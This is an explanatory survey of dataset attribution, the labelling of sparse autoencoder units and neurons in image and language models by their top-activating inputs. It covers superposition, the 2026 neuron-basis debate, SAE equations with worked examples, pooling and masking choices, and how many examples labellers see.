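# Dataset Attribution: Labelling Sparse Units by Their Top-Activating Inputs

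## Sparse units and why they need labels

Dataset attribution is a method for naming the internal units of a neural network. A researcher runs a collection of images or texts through the network, sorts them by how strongly one unit responds to each, and names the unit after what the first few have in common. If the top photographs all show water, the researcher names the unit "water". Papers seldom use the term "dataset attribution" and instead refer to a unit's top-activating, maximally activating or dataset examples. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, participants saw five "top activating images" per unit and had to find the concept behind them. The method takes few resources and is easy to follow, but it is harder to say how far to trust the names it produces. That depends partly on what these units are and why researchers build them.

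### Neurons, polysemanticity and superposition

A layer of a neural network represents an input, such as an image, part of an image, or a word, as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called an activation vector. The obvious components to study are the neurons, each of which produces one of these numbers. If every neuron responded to only one subject, such as wheels or fur, a researcher could interpret the network one neuron at a time.

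Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). The usual example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to unrelated inputs is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of 1,000 dimensions has at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network could therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. A neuron is one axis of this space, and many concept directions have a small component along it, so the neuron would respond to a mix of unrelated concepts.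 On this view, researchers should look for the concept directions instead of interpreting individual neurons.

### The dispute over neurons

That account persuaded much of the field, but in 2026 several groups disputed it. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how few components are needed to reproduce one behaviour of a language model, choosing a verb that agrees with its subject ("The secretaries near the cars have"). They held every component outside a chosen set at its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score, which was comparable to the result for the learned units meant to replace neurons. Neurons had looked worse in earlier work partly because researchers had built circuits from the neurons' combined output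 instead of their individual activations, which made the circuits about 100 times as large. The result shows that a small set of neurons can reproduce a behaviour, but each of those neurons may still respond to two unrelated things.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a broader criticism, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had worked on the original Inception v1 studies and now argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for that network. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata reexamined the cat-and-car neuron and found that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret,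 where almost none had been before. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron "poles" (positive and negative activations counted separately) have one main job and another 7 percent have two related ones. Cammarata thinks much of the remaining mess comes from neurons whose various responses grew out of a single original one. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

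Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and concedes that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as a single thing. In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University describes the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings.

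Two studies from November give firmer numbers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. They found that most neurons have one dominant role, though some are polysemantic. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, qualifies the sparsity result. Across 23 open models, larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token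 (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the count rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is a lot to interpret for one token even if each neuron is clean.

Even if neurons turn out to be the better units to study, learned dictionaries would still be useful, because networks also store information in places that have no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running sum that a transformer's layers read from and write to, but not in the neurons. Many dictionaries decompose this stream. Neurons also come without labels, as learned units do, so researchers need a way to label units whichever kind they study.

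### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few elements from a large learned dictionary. Each element is a sparse unit. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, give a standard form. The encoder computes how active each unit is:

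$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, with $D$ numbers in it. The index $i$ runs over the $F$ units of the dictionary, and $F$ is usually much larger than $D$. The vector $\mathbf{w}^{enc}_i$ holds the encoder weights of unit $i$, the number $b^{enc}_i$ is its bias, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The output $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the unit's activation. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

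$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

The vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that unit $i$ adds, $\mathbf{c}$ is a fixed offset, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make the following quantity small, on average over many inputs:

$$\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|^2 + \lambda \left( f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_F\| \right)$$

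The left-hand term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The right-hand term adds a penalty for every active unit, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This example uses an invented dictionary of three units for two-dimensional vectors. The input is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4)$, the offset is zero and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Unit | Encoder weights | Bias | Decoder direction | Activation on (3, 4) |
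|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | (1, 0) | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | ReLU(−2) = 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | −0.1 | (0.6, 0.8) | ReLU(4.9) = 4.9 |

Only unit 3 is active, and the reconstruction is 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.01 and the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 4.9 = 0.49, for a total of 0.50. Units 1 and 2 could have reconstructed the input exactly, with activations of 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been 0.70. Training therefore favours using one unit instead of two, even though the reconstruction is slightly less accurate.

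On a real model this pressure produces extreme sparsity. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, and in each of them fewer than 300 units on average were active on a given token. Units that never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens, called "dead" units, made up roughly 2 percent of the smallest dictionary, 35 percent of the middle one and 65 percent of the largest. A dead unit has no top examples. Dense units are also a problem, because they fire on so many inputs that a handful of top examples covers only a small fraction of them.

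Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels. The loss rewards good reconstruction and few active units, and the resulting units are identified only by number. The unit that Templeton and colleagues call "Golden Gate Bridge" is number 31164353 in their autoencoder. Even modest dictionaries have tens of thousands of units, too many to study each one slowly. In the survey for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, people took 25 minutes on average to deal with two units, though naming was only part of their task. At that pace, one person would need about 3,400 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 units. A quick look at each unit's top examples, by a person or a language model, is therefore appealing.

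### What a label claims

One of the two units in that survey responded to bodies of water in a collection of bird photographs. Labelling it "water" can mean three different things, and papers do not always make clear which meaning applies.

The label may be a claim about when the unit fires, such as that it is active when there is water in the picture. A record of inputs and activations is enough to check this. The check has two parts, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity (when the unit is active, the concept is present) and sensitivity (when the concept is present, the unit is active). They had more trouble measuring sensitivity.

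The label may also be a representation claim, that the network uses this direction to stand for water. In that case, "water" has to fit the unit better than other plausible labels do. In photographs of birds, water tends to appear with ducks and gulls, flat horizons and large areas of grey-blue, so a unit that stood for any of these would have many of the same top examples.

A label may also be an effect claim, about what the unit does to the output. If the label "water" is right in this sense, raising the unit's activation should shift later results in a way that fits water. For example, a bird classifier might lean towards gulls. Testing this requires changing the activation and observing the effect, which is why Templeton and colleagues treat influence on behaviour as a separate claim to establish after specificity.

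The inputs that activate a unit do not always reveal its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the word "John" to the output in two settings, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though it has one simple effect on the output. The automated description of when it activates does not mention John.

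*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also gives a mathematical reason why a firing claim cannot stand in for an effect claim. The proof is roughly as follows. Given observed activation vectors $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_n$ and the network's output for each, the differences $\mathbf{x}_i - \mathbf{x}_1$ span at most $n-1$ dimensions. If they do not span the whole space, there is a nonzero vector $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ at right angles to all of them. The term $\boldsymbol{\zeta} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1)$ is zero on every observed input, so adding it to the function that turns activations into output leaves the fit to the observations unchanged. But it changes the estimated effect of any intervention that pushes the activation partly along $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$, and rescaling $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ can give that effect any value. This ambiguity disappears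 only if the observed activations vary in every direction of the space. Anyone who has the network can still measure the effect by carrying out the intervention, but examining a few top examples cannot replace doing so.

### Pixel attribution and training data attribution

A label does not explain how a unit came to exist, though the word "attribution" may lead readers to confuse dataset attribution with two other methods.

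Pixel attribution marks the pixels in one image that affected a given output, usually as a heat map. Dataset attribution takes one unit and searches across whole inputs for those that activate it most. The two methods have complementary weaknesses. Heat maps show which parts of an image the network used, but, as *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) points out, they often fail to explain what those parts represent to the network.

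Training data attribution estimates which training examples shaped a model's behaviour. The direct way is to remove an example, train again and compare, and for large networks the cost makes that impractical. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents the standard substitute, the influence function, which estimates what would follow from giving one training example slightly more weight. In the notation of Kowal and colleagues:

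$$\mathcal{I}(z, \phi) = -\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training example, $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights, and $\phi$ is the behaviour of interest. Read from the right, the formula takes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on $z$ with respect to the weights, corrects it for the curvature of the loss (the matrix $H$), and computes how much $\phi$ responds. Unlike dataset attribution, this involves a counterfactual about training. The images that dataset attribution searches need not have been in the training set.

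The two are nevertheless related. Kowal and colleagues let $\phi$ be the activation of a chosen direction, which may be that of a sparse unit. To simplify the calculation, they replace the curvature matrix and a second matrix of derivatives with the identity, and drop the comparison with what the model would have written by itself. This leaves the dot product of the direction with the example's activation vector, which is very nearly the number that dataset attribution sorts by. The shortcut took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full calculation took 1,170 seconds. Its known flaw is that it gives high scores to examples that resemble what the model already produces, from which the model has little left to learn.

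A small exploratory study from December 2025 compared the two rankings for sparse units. It used an SAE with 16,384 units, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and 10,000 documents. For each of 20 units, it compared the 200 most influential documents with the 200 that activated the unit most. The average overlap, measured as the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.468, or roughly 128 shared documents out of 200. Two random lists would score about 0.01. For a unit that responds to "short", the influential documents included articles on short films and short stories, and also one on cost curves. The study probably overstates the agreement, because the calculation started from the unit's top examples and the pool of documents was small. Even so, for some units the influential documents were rarely among the top examples.

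## How inputs are ranked and how many are shown

A short program can rank a dataset's images for every unit in a dictionary at once. The ranking involves several choices, some of which change which images rank highest and therefore what the unit is named.

### Choosing the images and recording activations

The first choice is the probing dataset, since a concept missing from it cannot appear among the top examples. Many studies use ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and 50,000 for validation. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) searches the whole training set to label sparse units learned with an alternative to the SAE. Specialised models call for specialised images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) uses about 1,000 test photographs of aircraft for an aircraft classifier. The probing dataset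 can also differ from the one used to train the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains its SAEs on ImageNet but takes top examples from two other collections, COCO and Broden.

The researcher then runs each image through the network and the SAE and records the activations. Most of these studies examine vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each patch. Many of these transformers also compute a vector, called the CLS token, that represents the whole image. The SAE can take either kind of vector as input.

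Storing all the vectors takes a lot of space. *Module saev*, the guide to a software package for training SAEs on vision transformers, gives the example of a common model that produces 197 vectors per image, each with 768 four-byte numbers. For 1.2 million images, the vectors from a single layer fill 723 gigabytes. Ranking the images takes much less space, because a program can keep a running list of the highest-activating images for each unit and discard the rest.

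### Removing dead and dense units

Dead units, which never fire, are excluded first. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 8,192 units on the image encoder of Gemma 3, a model that reads both images and text. Of these, 7,690 were alive.

Units that fire on only a handful of images are harder to deal with, because those images may have something in common by accident. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, set a cutoff by checking what the network loses without these units. They counted the training images that activate each unit, removed the units below a given count, and measured how well the original classifier worked on the dictionary's reconstructions:

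$$1 - \frac{L(\hat{\mathbf{a}}) - L(\mathbf{a})}{L(\mathbf{0}) - L(\mathbf{a})}$$

Here $L(\mathbf{a})$ is the classifier's loss on the original activation vectors, $L(\hat{\mathbf{a}})$ is its loss on the reconstructions, and $L(\mathbf{0})$ is its loss when every vector is zero. For example, losses of 1.0, 1.3 and 7.0 would give 1 − 0.3/6 = 0.95. De Santis and colleagues chose the highest cutoff that lowered this figure by no more than about 1 percent.

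In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) excluded dense units, removing every unit that was active on more than 0.1 percent of images. They also removed units with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background. Filters like these make a benchmark cleaner, but its results then describe rare, foreground units and may not hold for the rest of the dictionary.

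### Pooling patches into one score

When a dictionary works on patches, each image has many activations for a unit, and the sort needs a single number. Let $\mathbf{x}_{I,p}$ be the activation vector of patch $p$ in image $I$, and let $P$ be the number of patches. The two usual scores for unit $i$ are:

$$S_i^{\max}(I) = \max_{p} f_i(\mathbf{x}_{I,p}) \qquad\qquad S_i^{\text{mean}}(I) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} f_i(\mathbf{x}_{I,p})$$

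The following example uses an invented unit that responds to water, and six images with four patches each.

| Image | Patch activations | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: open lake | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B: calm sea | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: river bank | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 6 | 3 |
| D: garden with a birdbath | 9, 0, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.25 |
| E: street with a puddle | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | 2 |
| F: dry field | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

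For the same unit and dataset, the top three images are D, E and C when ranked by maximum, and A, B and C when ranked by mean. Someone who saw the birdbath, the puddle and the river bank might call the unit "small pools of water", while someone who saw the lake, the sea and the river bank might call it "open water".

Ranking images by their maximum patch activation ignores how much of the image the unit covers. This suits a unit that detects something small, such as an eye or a wheel, but one odd patch can put an image at the top of the list. Ranking by the mean gives the same order as ranking by total activation, since every image has the same number of patches, and it favours textures, backgrounds and close-ups.

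Ranking images by mean activation can place a faint response across the whole picture above a strong response in one place, and smaller patches make this more likely. Gemma 3's encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors per image, so an activation of 10 on a single patch gives a mean of about 0.0024. An image with an activation of 0.01 on every patch would rank higher. InternVL3-14B, which Ferrando and colleagues also studied, has an encoder that produces only 256 vectors per image, so the single strong patch gives a mean of 0.039 and ranks first. Some SAEs, including theirs, keep only the largest activations at each patch and set the others to zero, which removes some of the faint responses.

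Ferrando and colleagues describe the mean as the typical rule, but the choice varies, even within one paper. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* uses the mean to choose the images for labelling and the maximum to compute the monosemanticity score, which measures how alike a unit's images are. The images used to label a unit may therefore differ from those that count most towards its score. Valentin and colleagues avoid this problem by training their dictionaries on the CLS token, so each image has only one activation per unit.

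### Ranking patches instead of images

A researcher can also rank individual patches without pooling. The saev software finds the 128 patches that activate a unit most and displays each image that contains at least one of them. Sharma's network divides each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid, which gives about 49,000 patches for the 1,000 test photographs. Sharma kept the top 50 patches for each unit.

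In the example above, the five strongest patches have activations of 9, 8, 6, 5 and 5. They come from images D, E, C, A and A, so five patches yield four images. Each image enters the list with its strongest patch, so the images appear in the same order as under maximum pooling, and only their number differs. If a unit fires across whole images, a few images can fill the list. With 49 patches per image, 128 patches may come from as few as three images, which a viewer could mistake for strong evidence of a pattern.

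Ranking patches also makes it natural to show only the patch, which removes distractions but can be hard to recognise without its surroundings. A patch of grey metal might belong to an engine, a wing or a fuselage. Sharma therefore saved each patch with the full photograph, so that a viewer could check one against the other.

### Heat maps and masks

A whole image does not show which part of it activated the unit, so researchers often overlay a heat map that colours each part by the unit's activation there. The grid of activations is much coarser than the image, so bilinear interpolation fills in the pixels between patch centres with a weighted average of the nearest values. For example, a pixel halfway between the centres of two neighbouring patches with activations of 8 and 4 gets a value of 6.

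The result looks more precise than it is. Each position on Sharma's 7 by 7 grid covers about 2 percent of the picture, and Sharma lists coarse localisation among the study's limitations. In transformers, the vector for a patch also contains information from other patches, so a bright spot shows where the unit fired, but what made it fire may be elsewhere in the image.

Dictionaries trained on whole-image vectors have no patch activations to display, so researchers have to construct a map. Mao and colleagues trained their units on the CLS token for most of their models, then applied them to the patch vectors of the selected images. This assumes that a direction has the same meaning in both kinds of vector. De Santis and colleagues instead averaged the network's own feature maps, weighted by the unit's decoder weights, and set negative values to zero.

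A stricter alternative to a heat map is a mask, which hides every patch where the unit is inactive. Ferrando and colleagues compared the two by giving a language model the top five images for each unit, with either heat maps or masks, and asking it for a label. They judged the labels by generating images from each one and measuring how often such an image activated the unit more than a random photograph did. For Gemma 3, the figure was 0.791 with heat maps and 0.723 with masks, where 0.5 is chance. For InternVL3-14B, there was almost no difference (0.775 and 0.768).

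Masks were better than heat maps at keeping what surrounds the active region out of the label. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 units for which labels from top images and labels from an intervention differed most in how well they matched the active region. Many of the intervention labels described a background, such as branches, while the label from top images named an animal that tended to appear in front of it. With InternVL3-14B, this happened for 125 of the 300 units when the model was given heat maps, but only 19 when it was given masks. Because the units were chosen for their disagreement, these are not error rates for a whole dictionary, but they show that a language model can be told where a unit fires and still name the most prominent object in the image.

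### Writing the label

A person or a model then has to describe what the images have in common. Sharma did this by hand. To decide where to start, Sharma ranked the units by their average activation over their top 50 patches and saved the patches of the first 100 units for inspection. The descriptions are often longer than a single name. For example, unit 2545 responds only on Boeing 737s, mainly to the rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine.

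To label thousands of units, most researchers use a vision-language model. Valentin and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini that the images all strongly activate the same feature and asked for the shared concept in a phrase or short sentence. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, gave GPT-5.5 a grid of images with their activation strengths on a scale from 0 to 10. They included three solved examples in the prompt, one of them "white and brown dogs", and asked the model to complete a sentence about the main thing the neuron finds.

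Both prompts are worded as if there were one main concept. Neither includes the option of answering that the images have nothing in common or fall into two groups. A polysemantic unit will therefore probably get a single confident label, whereas a person like Sharma could note a second pattern.

De Santis and colleagues take more precautions. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate the unit and ten that do not. Half of the inactive images are random, and the other half are those most similar to the active ones, which pushes the model towards finer distinctions. The prompt forbids the dataset's class names, and they try again if the model uses one. They then merge units whose labels mean nearly the same thing. They still treat each name as a hypothesis, so before using a concept in a new classifier, they have the model check up to 1,000 images for it. They train the classifier on those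 answers instead of on the unit's activations.

### From top patches to sparse units

Ranking inputs by activation is much older than the SAE. It became common with convolutional networks, in which each neuron scans the whole picture and produces a grid of activations. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) displayed the nine strongest activations of selected neurons next to the image patches that caused them. *Rich Feature Hierarchies for Accurate Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation* (Girshick et al., 2014) treated single neurons as object detectors. It used a neuron to score about 10 million image regions, sorted them, removed near-duplicates and displayed the highest-scoring ones. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou et al., 2015) asked people to identify what a neuron's top images had in common. It found neurons that detected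 objects such as table lamps in a network trained only to recognise types of scene.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the labelling of neurons. Their dataset, Broden, has pixel-level labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron, they found the threshold that only 0.5 percent of its activations exceed, across all images and positions. They enlarged the activation grid to the size of the image, marked the area above the threshold, and compared it with the area people had labelled with each concept. They divided the total overlap of the two areas across the dataset by their total union, and counted the neuron as a detector for the concept if the result exceeded 0.04. Unlike a short list of top images, this method includes every strong activation in the dataset.

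To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images per neuron with the strongest regions highlighted. The raters accepted 37 percent of the automatic names in the first layer and 71 percent in the fifth. They accepted 82 percent of the names written by other people in the first layer and 91 percent in the fifth. These percentages cover only neurons that people had already been able to interpret.

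*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reviews two later methods that do not need labelled pixels. MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) takes a neuron's 15 top-activating images and searches for a description that is likely for the active regions but unlikely for images in general. CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score the 100 top images against a list of candidate concepts.

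Researchers then applied the procedure to sparse units with few changes. The saev guide lists a 2024 post by Hugo Fry as the first public work to train an SAE on a vision transformer. The table includes *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) because it samples the top images in an unusual way, although it studies ordinary neurons rather than sparse units.

| Work | Images searched | Ranking rule | Number used |
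|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues (history, neurons) | Broden | strongest regions | 15, shown to raters |
| MILAN, 2022 (history, neurons) | depends on the network | strongest images, active regions marked | 15 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 2023 (history, neurons) | any unlabelled collection | mean over positions | 100, compared by a program |
| *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (neurons) | 23,000 image-text pairs | activation | 5, spread over the top 20 |
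| Mao and colleagues | COCO validation set and Broden | activation | 5 |
| Ferrando and colleagues | separate evaluation images | mean | 5 |
| Valentin and colleagues | ImageNet training set | CLS token, no pooling | 8 to label; the next 50 and 50 random ones to score |
| De Santis and colleagues | the classifier's own dataset | activation | 10, plus 10 inactive |
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | birds, ImageNet subset, Caltech 101 | mean | 10: 5 to label, 5 to test |
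| Karmacharya and colleagues | ImageNet training set | activation | 25 in the text, 9 in the prompt |
| Sharma | about 1,000 aircraft photographs | patches | 50 patches |
| *Module saev* | chosen by the user | patches | all images among the top 128 patches |

Karmacharya and colleagues give two different numbers. They report 25 top images per unit in their description of the method, but nine in a figure caption, and their prompt contains a three-by-three grid. The model may have seen nine of the 25, but they do not explain the difference. None of the works includes a detailed argument for its number, and the choice seems to be based largely on convenience, such as how many pictures fit in a row.

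### How much of a unit's firing the examples cover

Whether five or 15 images are many depends on how often the unit fires. Suppose a unit is active on a share $p$ of the $N$ images in the dataset. It then fires on $pN$ images, and the top $k$ examples cover this fraction of them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{k}{pN}$$

One advantage of sparse units is that a short list of top-activating inputs can show a sizeable part of what activates them. In a dataset of 50,000 images, a unit that is active on 0.1 percent of images fires on 50 of them, so 15 examples cover 30 percent of its firings. For a neuron that is active on half of all images, 15 examples would cover 0.06 percent.

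The advantage shrinks as the dataset grows. In the ImageNet training set of 1.28 million images, the same unit fires on 1,280 images, and 15 examples cover about 1.2 percent of them. A researcher would have to show 384 images to get back to 30 percent.

| Examples shown | Coverage, 50,000 images | Coverage, 1.28 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 50% | 2.0% |
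| 100 | 100%, plus 50 images on which the unit is silent | 7.8% |

A share of 0.1 percent is also optimistic, since Gu and colleagues allowed no more than that in their benchmark. In one of Valentin and colleagues' dictionaries, each image activates 32 of 4,096 units. The average unit is active on 0.78 percent of images, or about 10,000 in the ImageNet training set, and the eight images used to label it are 0.08 percent of those. Karmacharya and colleagues' dictionaries for a vision transformer are denser, with 128 or 384 of 2,048 units active at a time. An average unit in them fires on at least 80,000 training images, so even 25 examples cover no more than about 0.03 percent.

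Some of Valentin and colleagues' labels show that a unit can respond to inputs unlike its top few. The five most active units for a photograph of velvet include one labelled "Mop heads and cleaning accessories" and another labelled "Long, cylindrical food items". These labels may fit the eight images that produced them very well, but the units evidently also respond to something in the velvet, perhaps a texture or shape that the labels do not mention.

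Coverage counts strong and weak firings equally, so it can differ considerably from the share of a unit's effect that the top examples account for. A label can also be good when coverage is low. Ferrando and colleagues kept the number of examples at five and varied how many images they searched. The labels improved as the search grew, although the gains became small beyond about 15,000 images. A larger search lowers coverage, but it also finds images that activate the unit more strongly, and these may show the concept more clearly. Two of their four quality measures test a label on the top images of another dataset, which favours labels that fit the strongest activations. The other two use generated images and showed the same trend.

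### What a larger number gains and costs

Showing more examples mainly improves the chance of noticing a second concept. If one in five of a unit's strong firings comes from something unrelated to the rest, and these are spread evenly through the ranking, five examples will miss the second concept about 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵), and 15 examples will miss it 3.5 percent of the time. Sharma kept 50 patches per unit and could record that a unit for the cockpits of old warplanes occasionally fires on the nose of an aircraft, which five patches might well not have shown. If the second concept produces only weak activations, however, neither five nor 15 examples will include it.

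More examples also take more time to inspect. A vision-language model can process a large grid, but each image in it is small. When De Santis and colleagues had a model check images for a concept, using grids of 25 was much cheaper but slightly less accurate than checking one image at a time. Activations also get weaker further down the ranking, and a label that has to fit all the images may become vague. For a very rare unit, the list eventually includes images that don't activate the unit at all, as with the 100 examples in the table above.

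To test a label, researchers also need to hold back some images. Valentin and colleagues, for example, use the eight strongest images to write the label, then score it on the next 50 strongest and 50 random ones. In the dictionary with 32 active units per image, a random image has less than a 1 percent chance of activating the average unit. The test therefore mostly measures whether a label separates strong activations from none, and gives little information about activations in between.

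*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* uses the images ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 to write the description, and those ranked 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 to test it. The labeller sees only five images, but they cover more of the ranking than the top five would. The test images also activate the neuron about as strongly as the images used to write the description.

No published study appears to vary only the number of examples shown for sparse units. The closest evidence is a comparison in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* between descriptions based on those five top images and descriptions based on five random ones. A language model predicted activations from each description, and a higher score meant a closer match with the real activations. All the test images came from the top 20, which favours the descriptions based on top images. For neurons that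 respond to text, these descriptions scored 0.240, against 0.149 for those based on random images. For neurons that respond to images, they still scored only slightly higher, at 0.160 against 0.140.

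## The view that top examples are enough for a sparse unit

Labelling a unit from its top five or ten images leaves out nearly all the data. This is easier to defend for a sparse unit than for a dense neuron, because a sparse unit is inactive on most inputs and its strongest activations may account for most of what it does.

### The argument from sparsity

A unit adds nothing to the SAE's reconstruction when its activation is zero. A label therefore only has to explain the few inputs on which the unit fires, and the top examples all come from those inputs.

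Coverage may also be too harsh a measure, because a unit adds a vector eight times as long at an activation of 8 as at an activation of 1. Suppose a unit fires on 50 images, ten with an activation of 8 and 40 with an activation of 1. The top ten are only 20 percent of the firings, but they account for 67 percent of the total activation (80 of 120). If contribution is measured by squared length, as reconstruction error is, they account for 94 percent (640 of 680).

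Strong activations are also less likely to come from unrelated concepts. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a unit will respond slightly to concepts other than its own. If an unrelated concept's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the unit's direction, that concept at a strength of 5 produces an activation of about 0.5, the same as the unit's own concept at a strength of 0.5. An activation of 0.5 could therefore come from either concept. To produce an activation of 5, the unrelated concept would need a strength of 50, while the unit's own concept would need a strength of only 5.

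Natural images also have the practical advantage that nobody has to list the possible concepts beforehand. Network Dissection could only find concepts that people had labelled in Broden. Top images can reveal a concept that few people would have put on such a list. For example, when Hugo Fry trained an SAE on CLIP's image encoder in 2024, one unit's top images had Italy in common, and included Italian writing and a photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in ".it".

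### How researchers have used top images

Fry displayed the 16 highest-activating ImageNet images for each unit and named many units from these grids. Fry also asked whether such images could mislead, and generated synthetic images that strongly activate a few of the units. The synthetic image for a tennis unit contained rackets, balls and wristbands, which agreed with the photographs.

Other early work combined top images with different methods. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* that Gytis Daujotas extracted interpretable units from CLIP in 2024 and used them to edit an image generator's output, which tests the units' effects. Rao and colleagues (2024) named units by comparing them with words encoded by CLIP's text encoder, so the names did not depend on someone looking at a grid of images. They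 then built a classifier on the named concepts.

Lim and colleagues trained their own dictionary, PatchSAE, on the patches of CLIP. It has 49,152 units, and they interpret each one through its top "reference images". They also compute how often the unit fires, how strongly it fires on average, and how widely its activation is spread over ImageNet's classes. For the last of these they use label entropy:

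$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of the unit's activation that comes from images of class $c$. A unit that fires on a single class has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four classes has an entropy of about 1.39. Low entropy tends to indicate a specific object, while an interpretable unit with high entropy may respond to a style that many classes share.

These statistics complicate the argument from sparsity, because a unit can be very sparse and still have top images with nothing obvious in common. Lim and colleagues found two large clusters of units, one that fired rarely and weakly and one that fired more often and more strongly. Many of the high-entropy units in the first cluster were uninterpretable, and the second cluster contained more interpretable units.

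Lim and colleagues also removed units and measured how well CLIP classified ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 68.25 percent with the original activations, 64.82 percent with the SAE's reconstruction, and 0.1 percent with every unit switched off. Removing the units that fired most often for a class sharply reduced accuracy, whereas removing random units had little effect until many were gone. The units clearly carry information about classes, but this experiment does not test any single unit's label.

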